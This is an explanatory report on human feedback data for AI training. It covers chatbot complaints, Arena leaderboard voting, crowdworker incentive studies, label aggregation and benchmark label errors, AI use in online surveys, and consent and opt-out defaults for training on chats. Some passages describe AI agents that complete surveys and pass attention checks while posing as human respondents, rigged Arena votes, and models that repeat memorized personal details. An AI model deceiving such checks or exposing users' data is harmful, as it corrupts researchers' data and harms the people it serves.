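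Another explanation is that many complaints apply only to the person who made them. Don-Yehiya's team gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Training a model to answer the original request with a vegan recipe would teach it to do so for everyone. The team used a model to screen real complaints, and it classified only 48% as ones that should affect answers to other users. A human reviewer agreed with most of these classifications. Liu's team trained on complaints without this screening, which would explain the lower WildBench scores, because a model that adds requirements the user never stated will do badly on detailed requests.

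Kleine Buening's method does not remove the problem. When a user asks for an email in a more formal tone, training discourages words such as "Hey" in similar emails. This is useful in an assistant that serves one person but may not be in one that serves millions. The method probably did better for two reasons. It adjusted the model's response token by token instead of teaching it to copy a rewritten answer, and it started with stronger models and a selected set of chats.

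Don-Yehiya's team did not train a model. The researchers expect their findings to carry over to training, but fixing one answer for one user is easier than learning a lesson that improves answers to other people. None of the three teams ran all the methods on the same models and conversations, so their results can't show how much each difference matters.

### Voting between anonymous chatbots

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. Visitors type a request and read two answers without knowing which models wrote them. They can vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The site then reveals the models' names. According to its *FAQ*, Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the standard reward model.

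Visitors to Arena get free use of leading chatbots and early access to unreleased ones, which appear under codenames. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 20% of comparisons to involve only public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

Once an unreleased model has at least 1,000 votes, Arena privately sends the results to its developer. It also gives the developer conversation data to help improve the model, after using software to remove personal details. Researchers get part of the data through public releases. In a message to visitors, LMArena wrote that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained", but it didn't say which models or how.

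LMArena voters know they are judging answers, so they are less unwitting than people who solve CAPTCHAs. But they may not realize that their votes and conversations are also part of a commercial service. In September 2025, LMArena began selling AI developers and other companies evaluations that include samples of the feedback.

The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put Arena's annualized revenue at $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay based on usage, so this revenue may not recur. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said the company competed "for the same dollar" as companies that supply paid human labelers. Arena's only direct rival, Yupp, had closed in March. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported a valuation of $3.1 billion that October.

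Counts of Arena's votes conflict, possibly because they measure different things. In January 2026, LMArena reported 50 million votes since the previous May. Five months later, The Next Web reported a total of more than 10 million evaluations.

### How well the votes reflect quality

Arena cannot use control items or agreement checks, so each vote affects the ratings directly. The 200,000 false answers that pranksters sent to reCAPTCHA had no effect, but *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites research in which a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed Arena's top rankings. Hiding the models' names from voters does not fully prevent this, since researchers have shown that an attacker can often work out which model wrote an answer. Logins and limits on how often people vote would make such attacks harder.

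Rankings can change without any attack. The same paper's analysis found that removing about three specifically chosen votes in every 100,000 could be enough to change the top positions. This is stronger evidence that the leading models are close than that the votes are bad. In another study that the paper cites, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Random votes pull results toward a tie. A model that truly wins 60% of comparisons would win 59% after such a change, a difference that matters mainly when models are close.

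A dispute in 2025 concerned private testing. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. This can inflate the published rating, because the best result may be partly due to luck. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and luck typically shifts each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

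Arena replied that every developer could test multiple versions and that new votes would soon remove any boost a score got from luck. It estimated this boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the much larger boost in the critics' paper came from a simulation with arbitrary settings. Arena now marks a pretested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

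Arena argued that any sizable gain must come from real improvements in a model, but this is true only if voters reward nothing else. A company that tests 50 versions can pick the one whose tone and formatting voters like most, and that version will also do well in new votes. Arena itself adjusts its ratings for style, which would be unnecessary if presentation had no effect on voters. *Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That is too strong as a general claim, since people can often tell when an answer is useless, but it is a fair description of votes on answers whose errors people can't see.

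Arena has also trained a reward model on millions of votes and uses it to rate new models before enough people have voted. Arena reports that the reward model predicts voters' preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models do, and that its rankings have a correlation above 0.98 with rankings from live votes. This is further evidence that human judgments contain information that AI judges lack, but it doesn't show that the voters are right, because a model trained to predict votes will also reproduce the voters' mistakes.

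Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same. The share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's win rate showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

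The rise held when the researchers followed the same voters over time and accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the requests. They identified voters by internet address, so one "voter" could be a whole office, and the data did not include the text of requests or answers. But the steady rankings make it unlikely that people had just become careless, because careless voting would have brought the stronger model's share closer to half.

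This matters for thumbs ratings, because users also judge those answers against a standard in their heads. A developer who combined ratings from 2023 and 2024 could mistake users' rising expectations for a decline in the model. Choices between two answers seem safer to combine across years. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using votes on other unchanged models to estimate how harsh people were each month, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A chatbot company could do the same by still showing some users an old model's answers, but those users would get worse answers.

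## How motivation and awareness affect label quality

A hurried ticket buyer and a paid typist can both transcribe a smudged word, and it isn't obvious that the typist will do it better. To find out, researchers need people to do the same task for different reasons. Comparing one channel with another isn't enough, because the tasks also differ, such as typing a word and choosing between two chatbot answers. Researchers have run many such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do short online jobs for small payments.

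### Telling people what the work is for

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 MTurk workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the second 9 cents, and so on down to 2 cents, and workers could stop after any image.

The researchers divided the workers at random into three groups with the same job and the same pay. They thanked the first group and told them they were marking tumor cells to help medical researchers. The second group heard only that they were marking "objects of interest". The third group heard the same, plus a warning that the researchers would not record their work.

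| | Told the purpose | Told nothing | Told the work would not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the center | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Knowing the purpose led people to label more images. The share who labeled five or more was 8.5 percentage points higher, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Knowing the purpose had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy appeared to be 2.5 points higher, but an analysis that counted every image and adjusted for the worker's country reduced the difference to 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

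Workers who were warned that the researchers would discard their answers labeled about as many images as workers who were told no purpose, but they were 7.2 points less accurate. The warning may have reduced accuracy by more than this, because slightly more of the warned workers quit before finishing an image, and those who quit would probably have been the least careful.

Chandler and Kapelner attribute the drop to the lack of checking, since workers have no reason to find the exact center of a cell if their work won't be checked. An exit survey fits this explanation, because workers in the third group did not rate the job as significantly less meaningful than workers in the second group did. However, only people who finished the job answered the survey.

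### Paying more, less or nothing

In some experiments, higher pay gets people to do more work but not better work. In 2009 Mason and Watts paid MTurk workers a fixed sum per task and let them do as many as they liked. Better-paid workers completed more tasks, but the quality was the same, as Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) report in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*. The method of payment mattered more than the amount, since workers made more effort when they were paid only for finishing a bundle of tasks than when they were paid for each one. Nesta's *What improves the performance of crowdworkers analysing tweets for disaster relief* describes an experiment in which higher pay made labels less accurate.

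Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result when they paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. After accepting the job, some workers were promised an extra dollar whatever they found, and some were promised it only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Each offer raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.3, or 6.5% of those planted.

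Ho and colleagues attribute the conflict to workers' beliefs about rejection. On MTurk, an employer can refuse to pay for bad work, and workers who don't know the standard have to guess it. When more money is at stake, they take more care to avoid rejection. In the earlier studies, either the tasks were easy enough to do well for little money, or extra instructions may have given workers a clearer idea of the standard.

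The team tested this by telling half of the workers that finding a single mistake was enough to earn the base payment. Every article had a mistake before its third line. This guarantee cut the average number of mistakes found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional dollar bonus. It made no significant difference when the bonus depended on the number of mistakes found. Workers with the guarantee were in nearly the same position as a CAPTCHA visitor, who has to pass one small test and gains nothing from further care.

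Across four tasks, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for quality improved work only where people who spent longer also did better. Reading "morning" in a fairly clear scan takes one look, so even someone who doesn't care will usually get it right. Finding a mistake in one of two long chatbot answers can take several minutes, and a user in a hurry won't do it. Lack of motivation should therefore damage chatbot ratings more than transcribed words, although the experiments included neither task.

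Mao and colleagues compared paid workers with unpaid volunteers on the same difficult task. Volunteers on the website Planet Hunters study graphs of a star's brightness and mark the small dips that occur when a planet passes in front of the star. The researchers used graphs to which astronomers had added artificial dips, so they knew the right answers. They paid 356 MTurk workers about $5 an hour, in one of three ways, to mark the same graphs.

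| | Marks that were correct (precision) | Dips found (recall) | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid volunteers | 65.6% | 51.8% | about 50 |
| Paid per minute | 71.3% | 49.7% | 35 |
| Paid per graph | 66.0% | 45.4% | 21 |
| Paid per mark | 63.5% | 48.5% | 28 |

Volunteers found the most dips, but workers paid by the minute were close behind and made fewer false marks. Workers paid per graph rushed and missed the most. Those paid per mark averaged 1.9 marks per graph, compared with 1.25 for volunteers, and were more often wrong. Even honest workers could do this, because many graphs are ambiguous and it is easy to see a dip when each mark earns money. The volunteers' times are not quite comparable with the workers', because the volunteers' version of the task sometimes included extra questions.

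Difficulty affected volunteers less than it affected paid workers. On the easiest graphs, volunteers' marks were less precise than those of people paid per graph or per minute. On the hardest graphs, volunteers' marks were more precise than those of people paid per graph or per mark. But some Planet Hunters volunteers are keen amateur astronomers, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who have no interest in the task. Unpaid people who choose a task because they like it are more like ESP players than website visitors solving CAPTCHAs.

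Paying people for agreement can also improve accuracy. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by Shaw, Horton and Chen, reports an experiment in which MTurk workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. The ESP Game similarly rewarded agreement, but this also encouraged players to type the most obvious words.

### People who do not know that they are labeling

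None of these experiments directly tests unwitting contributors. The paid workers had all accepted a job, and the volunteers knew that astronomers would use their marks. Chandler and Kapelner hid the purpose of the labels from some workers, but those workers still knew they were labeling, and some guessed the purpose anyway. One worker who was told only about "objects of interest" assumed they were cells.

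A CAPTCHA company could easily test directly whether awareness affects accuracy. It would give everyone the same puzzles, tell a random half that their answers become training data, and compare the two groups' accuracy on items with known answers. Visitors who learn that their answers help digitize books might take more care. But visitors who learn that the system has no answer for one of the words, and so can't immediately check it, may treat that word as carelessly as workers treated cells that nobody would count.

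Unwitting visitors assume that the website checks both words, so they have a reason to type both correctly. Ignorance may therefore sometimes improve labels, even though it is troubling for consent. reCAPTCHA combined software with several visitors' votes and reached 99.1% accuracy, which is good evidence that a largely indifferent public can produce accurate labels for an easy task.

### Combining several answers

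One careless answer does little damage if several people answer independently and the majority decides. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each person is right 80% of the time. With three people, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five people, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

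This works because the errors are random, so when one person gets an item wrong, the others usually get it right. Now suppose everyone makes the same mistake on 10% of items, such as counting a streetcar as a bus. To keep an overall accuracy of 80%, each person must be right on 8/9 of the other items.

| People voting | All errors independent | Everyone wrong on the same 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
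| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 90.0% |

Adding voters cannot raise the last column above 90%. A company that measured quality by agreement would also be misled, because the streetcar labels would be among its most unanimous.

Majority voting can make labels worse. If only 40% of people read a confusing picture correctly, a majority vote of three people is right 35% of the time, and a vote of five only 32%. Systematic errors such as position bias are also common outside CAPTCHAs.

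People's errors also become less independent when they can see each other's answers. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* found that crowds did worse when respondents saw the consensus before answering than when they saw nothing. Many online rating sites show people the consensus before they rate. A thumbs rating in a private chat avoids this problem because the user doesn't see what other people thought of the answer.

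### Estimating how reliable each person is

A simple majority vote gives a careful person and a careless one equal weight. Researchers can use control items to tell them apart, but somebody has to know the answers in advance. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each person's reliability without known answers, which they wanted to use to combine different doctors' assessments of the same patients. Machine learning researchers took up the same problem when they began to buy labels from crowds. According to *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, this led to a lot of research on collecting and combining unreliable answers.

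The Dawid–Skene method has four steps:

1. Take the majority's answer to each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each person's responses with these guesses, and estimate how often that person gives each response for each possible true answer.
3. Recalculate the probable answer to every item, using these estimates to decide how much each person's response counts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

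Step 3 uses this formula for each possible answer k:

P(k is true | all responses) ∝ P(k) × P(first person's response | k) × P(second person's response | k) × …

Suppose that half of a set of photographs contain a bus. Step 2 suggests that, whether or not there is a bus, Ana is right 95% of the time and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana says that a photograph contains a bus, and Ben and Carl say it doesn't. The starting chances are equal, so they cancel out, and "bus" scores 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 while "no bus" scores 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The chance that there is a bus is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 89%, so Ana's label is more likely to be right than the majority's.

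The method can also neutralize bad habits. If someone answers "bus" to every photograph, their response multiplies both scores by 1 and changes nothing, because they would give it whether or not there was a bus. A control item would catch this person only if it showed a photograph without a bus.

Dawid and Skene assumed that people make mistakes independently, so if most people call a streetcar a bus, their method rates the majority as reliable and gives a lower rating to the careful person who disagrees.

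It also needs several answers from each person. A keen ESP player made thousands of guesses, but someone who solves an occasional CAPTCHA without logging in may give only one or two answers that a system can link to the same person. A control item is more useful for such people because it gives some evidence of how careful they were on a single visit.

### Errors that remain in finished datasets

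Even after checks like these, many wrong labels remain in datasets that researchers treat as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets. A test set is the part of a dataset that developers hold back to measure a model's accuracy.

For each dataset, the researchers had a model predict the labels and flagged examples where its prediction conflicted with the existing label. Five MTurk workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each example in a random sample if there were too many to review. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average across the datasets, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the estimated error rate was at least 3.3%. That rate is a minimum because nobody reviewed the labels that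 the model hadn't flagged.

Three of the datasets came from people playing a game or giving their opinions. The table's last column is calculated from the audit's counts and includes only examples where most reviewers agreed on a different label.

| Dataset | Where the labels came from | Wrong labels | Clearly a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, Draw! | Players drawing a named object | 10.1% | 5.7% |
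| Amazon Reviews | Customers' star ratings | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | Reviewers' own ratings | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | Paid crowdworkers | 5.8% | 2.9% |

Quick, Draw! had the highest error rate of the ten, with about 5 million wrong labels among 50 million drawings, as one would expect from a game without an agreement check. In about 1.3% of all drawings, most reviewers saw neither the named object nor the one the model had guessed. However, ImageNet had more errors than either collection of reviews, so labels from paid workers aren't always cleaner than those from the public. ImageNet's many similar categories also make it harder to label.

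An "error" in a review differs from an error in a drawing because a customer can't be wrong about how many stars they chose. Other people, however, may not be able to guess the rating from the text. Someone might praise a blender and give it one star because it arrived late. In the IMDB data, the five reviewers did not agree on any answer for 552 of the 725 labels that the audit counted as wrong, so most of those labels were ambiguous rather than clearly wrong.

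Northcutt and colleagues found that most errors were systematic. For example, a photograph of a tiger is more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player". A model can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a correct rule. On the mislabeled examples, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and scored worse against the corrected labels. These models are now old, but any model powerful enough to learn the pattern can make the same mistakes.

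The audit relied on a vote among five people, and as with any vote, the majority could be wrong. Northcutt and colleagues found cases in which all five reviewers agreed on a wrong correction.

### Careless people and AI-written answers

Researchers who run online surveys have studied careless answers closely because they depend on strangers who want to finish and get paid. To test whether people are reading, they often include control items called attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "agree" whatever the question says.

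Failing one check is weak evidence that all of a person's answers are bad. Justin Sulik, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, made this point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He argued that people's attention lapses even when they are trying hard, and that a boring, badly paid survey makes this worse. He expects 5–10% of the data from any platform to be junk.

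Carelessness can also produce systematic errors. A 2020 study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention claimed that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, but researchers who tried to replicate it found serious problems with the data. One of them, Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, later studied MTurk respondents with a history of bad answers. Many people had assumed these respondents were bots. When Litman's team showed them pictures of objects such as eggplants, 96% used the Indian English name, and the team confirmed in video interviews that they were real people.

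These respondents said yes more often than no, perhaps because answering yes can qualify them for more surveys. If enough people do this, rare behavior will look common no matter how many answers a researcher collects. Researchers can detect this by asking about something impossible, such as a meal at a fictional restaurant.

Language models gave paid workers a new shortcut. In mid-2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of MTurk workers used a language model to summarize a scientific abstract. Weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and a larger team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and put the share at about a third in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). Their software classified 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker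 had copied text, but only 9% when the worker had not.

The team then tried to discourage AI use in an experiment with 720 workers. Directly asking people not to use it, and displaying the abstract as an image that they couldn't copy, cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking for a summary "in your own words" had little effect. Self-reports were unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 workers whose answers contained clear signs of AI use admitted it.

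AI-written summaries did better on one ordinary measure, keeping 40.1% of the abstract's essential keywords compared with 31.2% for human-written ones, but they were also much more alike. Three workers who ask the same chatbot for an answer contribute closer to one vote than three, so both an agreement check and the Dawid–Skene method will treat a mistake they share as a reliable label.

More recent estimates are similar. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025), researchers flagged about 31% of answers in studies conducted after 2022 as AI-generated. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on a major platform said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. The 2026 paper also warns that existing detectors are meant for long texts, not the short, fragmentary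 answers people give in surveys, so estimates from software are less certain than they look.

All these figures describe people who get help from AI. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish these people from AI agents that complete whole surveys on their own. Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth professor, had built an agent that could pass standard quality checks, but they argued that this didn't show such agents were common. One of the five authors worked for Prolific and another had advised it.

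Two 2026 studies suggest different rates of AI agents among online survey respondents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% of responses elsewhere. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 6% to 41% of participants failed tests for AI, depending on the platform, while verified humans failed 2.4% of the time.

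Much of the difference may come from the tests. In the second study, 6% of Prolific respondents failed. If real people on Prolific fail as often as the verified humans did, and the tests detect every agent, about 4% of respondents were agents. The share would be lower if ordinary survey-takers are more careless than people whom researchers test in person, and higher if some agents pass.

A different weakness of the first study is that Prolific funded it and supplied the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans, but Westwood objected that outside researchers can't test it. Both studies found that the problem varies greatly between platforms.

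The responses that Prolific's tool flagged were mostly poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned bots. Real chatbots given the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure of quality. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that careful, coherent answers no longer show that the data is good. Attention checks can catch bored humans, but chatbots pass them easily. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, said he couldn't confidently predict the situation even a couple of months ahead.

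### People who only want to get past a gate

Survey-takers earn money for every survey they finish, so they have a reason to finish many and to automate the work. Paying people can therefore make AI-written answers more likely. A person who wants one email account has little reason to automate a CAPTCHA, because solving a second one gains them nothing and typing a word is quicker than asking a chatbot to read it. Somebody who wants thousands of accounts does have a reason to use software, and if the software passes the test, the system will record its guesses as human labels.

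Careless visitors are a manageable problem as long as they make different mistakes. If each visitor typed the unknown word correctly 96.1% of the time, the success rate on reCAPTCHA's control words, a majority of three would be right 99.6% of the time. If one visitor in 20 typed nonsense for the unknown word, a single answer would be right about 91% of the time, but a majority of three would still be right 97.9% of the time.

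A shortcut that many people take is more damaging. In a photo grid, the easiest shortcut is to ignore small or distant objects, such as a motorcycle at the end of a street. If most visitors do this and still pass the test, the system will record those tiles as empty.

| Channel | Typical random error | Typical systematic error | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA words | Typing slips, nonsense for the unknown word | Reading the same faint letter wrongly | Control words and votes |
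| CAPTCHA photographs | Stray clicks | Ignoring small objects, reading an unclear instruction the same way | Probably known tiles and votes |
| ESP Game | Odd guesses | Obvious words, shared jokes | Agreement between partners |
| Quick, Draw! | Scribbles | Misunderstanding the named object in the same way | No second player; later audits |
| Search clicks | Accidental clicks | Position bias, trust in the top result | Statistical correction |
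| Code suggestions | Hasty acceptances | Accepting code that looks right but has a hidden flaw | Whether the code stays, later complaints |
| Chatbot ratings and votes | Careless taps | Rewarding style, missing the same factual errors | Usually none for a single rating |
| Paid surveys and annotation | Lapses of attention | Habitual yes answers, text from the same AI model | Attention checks, control items, votes |

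## Consent: notices, defaults and the right to refuse

Control items and votes can make a label accurate, but they don't show that the person who supplied it agreed to do so. AI companies that train on chats usually say their users agreed by accepting the terms at sign-up and leaving a setting switched on. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits filed in 2026 dispute that this is consent.

### What valid consent requires

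People consent to something only if they have been told what it is, understand it, can refuse without losing something they need, and can change their minds later. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a similar standard. It requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", which rules out boxes ticked in advance, and to be as easy to withdraw as to give.

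| | CAPTCHA | Labeling game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Little or none beside the puzzle | Depends on the game | In policies and help pages |
| Understanding | Some visitors knew the purpose | Good where the designers explained it | Poor, on the evidence so far |
| Real choice | Solve it or leave | Nobody has to play | Most users can turn training off |
| Withdrawal | None | Players can stop, but their labels remain | Stops future use, but not past training |

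CAPTCHAs do worst on consent, because a visitor can't refuse the puzzle and still get the email account, and can't withdraw an answer such as "morning" once the system has merged it with other people's. European data protection law probably doesn't cover the typed word, since it contains no information about the person who typed it. The law does cover data about the visitor's device and behavior, which the website alone has had to explain since Google's role changed in April 2026. The visitor's main complaint about the word is the unpaid work, more than any loss of privacy.

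Games come closest to valid consent because people can choose not to play. The ESP Game's instructions left out its purpose, though, so players' consent wasn't fully informed. Pokémon Go informed players better, but consent also has to be specific, and agreeing to help build 3D maps for a game doesn't obviously cover using those maps for delivery robots.

Chatbot users have more choice than people asked to solve a CAPTCHA, since most can turn off training and keep using the service. But they also share far more, which can include a diagnosis, a quarrel with a spouse or a draft resignation letter, so it matters much more whether they know how their conversations are used.

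### What chatbot users know

Companies disclose that they train on chats, but users have to look for the disclosure. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them in their May 2025 versions. Nearly every main privacy policy left out practices that the company described in a linked policy or help page. OpenAI's rules on chats were spread over at least six documents. The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chat window, because the company's written policies didn't mention AI training.

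That study measured what companies disclose, which is only indirect evidence of what users understand. If privacy researchers found it hard to piece the documents together, few customers will have done so.

A 2024 survey of a representative sample of 3,270 British adults supports that guess. Most of the regular chatbot users did not know that companies could train on their data or that they could opt out (Grosse and Ebert, 2025, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*). Awareness may have risen since then, because in 2025 Anthropic made its users choose whether to let it train on their data.

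People may also know about training without realizing that it can involve human readers. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) asked someone who works with ChatGPT prompts whether users know that people read their chats, and the person said no. This is one insider's impression, but most people would have no way of noticing the practice.

### Terms at sign-up and settings that start switched on

A new user typically accepts the terms with one click. Permission to train then comes from an opt-out default, a separate setting that is already on and that the user has to find in order to refuse.

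King and colleagues stress that most people never change a default, especially one whose effects they can't see. If 10% of users changed the setting, whichever way it started, an opt-out default would enroll 90% of users and an opt-in default would enroll 10%. Enrollment would depend mostly on the default, so a company can't treat a high enrollment rate as evidence that users approve of training.

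Wording may influence people too. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues call this guilt-shaming, because turning the setting off feels like refusing to help others. That seems a little harsh, since the label roughly describes the setting's purpose, though it omits that contractors may read users' conversations.

The table compares personal and business accounts at three companies in late 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's help pages for Gemini. Some retention periods come from other reports.

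| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal chats | On unless the user turns it off | On unless the user turns it off | On unless the user turns it off |
| How long chats are kept with training on | In the user's history until deleted | Up to five years | 18 months by default |
| How long chats are kept with training off | In the user's history until deleted; temporary chats up to 30 days | 30 days | Up to 72 hours |
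| Effect of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whole conversation may be used for training, even after opting out | Whole conversation kept for up to five years and may be used for training | Rated conversation kept for up to three years |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default, unless someone sends feedback | No training without the customer's permission |

Anthropic's default is the newest. The company used to train on chats only if the user had agreed in advance, but it announced a change to this policy in August 2025. The Decoder reported that existing users had until September 28 to choose a setting, and after that they could not keep using Claude until they chose. This is better evidence of agreement than an untouched setting deep in a menu, because every active user had to respond. King and colleagues still classify the new arrangement as an opt-out default.

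Each company has exceptions that apply even when the setting is off. OpenAI has separate controls for voice chats and for the surrounding project material in Codex, its coding agent. It may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a program for sensitive security work, whatever the user has chosen. Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety software flags, including to train the models that detect misuse. Google (2026) tells Gemini users that their activity settings don't control whether it uses chats to create anonymized data for improving its services, and that human reviewers may still help with safety when the setting is off.

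Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default. Terms.Law (2026), an automated legal assessment, put the period at 72 hours when the user turns activity off. But if human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, because Google has already disconnected it from the account. Notebookcheck reports that the same applies to chats the user has rated.

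Of the exceptions to the training opt-out, the thumbs buttons are the easiest to trigger by accident. Suppose a woman turns training off, asks ChatGPT about a lump in her breast, and presses thumbs-down because the answer is vague. OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes this as something users can "still choose" to do. She pressed the button deliberately, but only to complain about one answer, and she had already refused to share her chats. OpenAI could settle what she meant by asking, after the press, whether it may use the conversation.

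Coding tools have moved the same way. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced on March 25 that from April 24 the company would train on data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that this data includes prompts, outputs, code snippets, file names, project structure and feedback. GitHub kept the settings of people who had already opted out, and it may share the data with its owner, Microsoft.

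Copilot's Business and Enterprise customers were unaffected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also treat businesses and consumers differently, and King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which businesses get by default the privacy that consumers have to ask for. Businesses do have duties that most individuals don't, such as protecting clients' secrets. But they also have lawyers who read the terms, so the customers best placed to understand the arrangement are excluded from it by default.

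### Why opting out does not reach a trained model

Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that a user's data will remain in models Anthropic has already trained and in training that has already started. A company can delete a stored conversation, but a model doesn't contain the conversation as a separate item to remove. Training turned it into small changes to the parameters, and every later change built on those.

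Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0, and training on a conversation moves the parameter halfway toward that conversation's label. Dana's conversation has the label 1, so the parameter moves to 0.5. Eli's has the label 0, so it moves back to 0.25. Dana then asks the company to remove her contribution. Without her conversation, the parameter would have stayed at 0. But subtracting the 0.5 that her conversation added gives −0.25 instead of 0, because the size of Eli's step depended on where Dana's had left the parameter.

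The reliable way to remove Dana's data from a model is to train it again without that data, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). A developer splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so removing one person's data means retraining only one model. This method doesn't suit chatbots well, because a language model trained on a small part of the data is much weaker than one trained on all of it.

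Companies also differ in how they treat old chats that they have stored but not yet used for training. Anthropic promises to leave these out of future training once the user opts out, while OpenAI promises only that new conversations will not be used. Taken literally, OpenAI's wording lets it train future models on chats from before the opt-out, so opting out early limits what it can use.

Regulators have a stronger remedy. According to King and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered three companies that misused personal data in AI systems to delete their algorithms as well as the data. None was a large chatbot developer. Deleting a trained model removes the complainant's contribution, but it also removes everyone else's, so a regulator seems unlikely to order it just because one person changed their mind.

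### The case for training by default

Companies defend the default partly by saying that it makes products better for everybody. OpenAI says that training on conversations makes its models more accurate and better at solving users' specific problems, and GitHub's product chief, Mario Rodriguez, pointed to higher acceptance rates after the company trained on data from Microsoft employees. Public experiments have found smaller and less consistent gains from chats, though none had access to nearly as much data as the companies hold.

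There is also a free-rider problem. One person's chats make almost no difference to a model, so each user would do best to keep theirs private and enjoy a product that other people's chats had improved. If everyone did that, nobody would get the improvement. An opt-out default avoids this without forcing objectors to take part.

The risk to one person is also usually small. A company trains on a vast number of conversations, and most contain nothing a stranger could use. But models sometimes memorize and repeat personal details, and King and colleagues note that nobody can easily estimate the risk from including any particular item. Even if training exposed only one user in a million, a service with 900 million users would expose 900 people, and those who had confided the most would be more likely to be among them.

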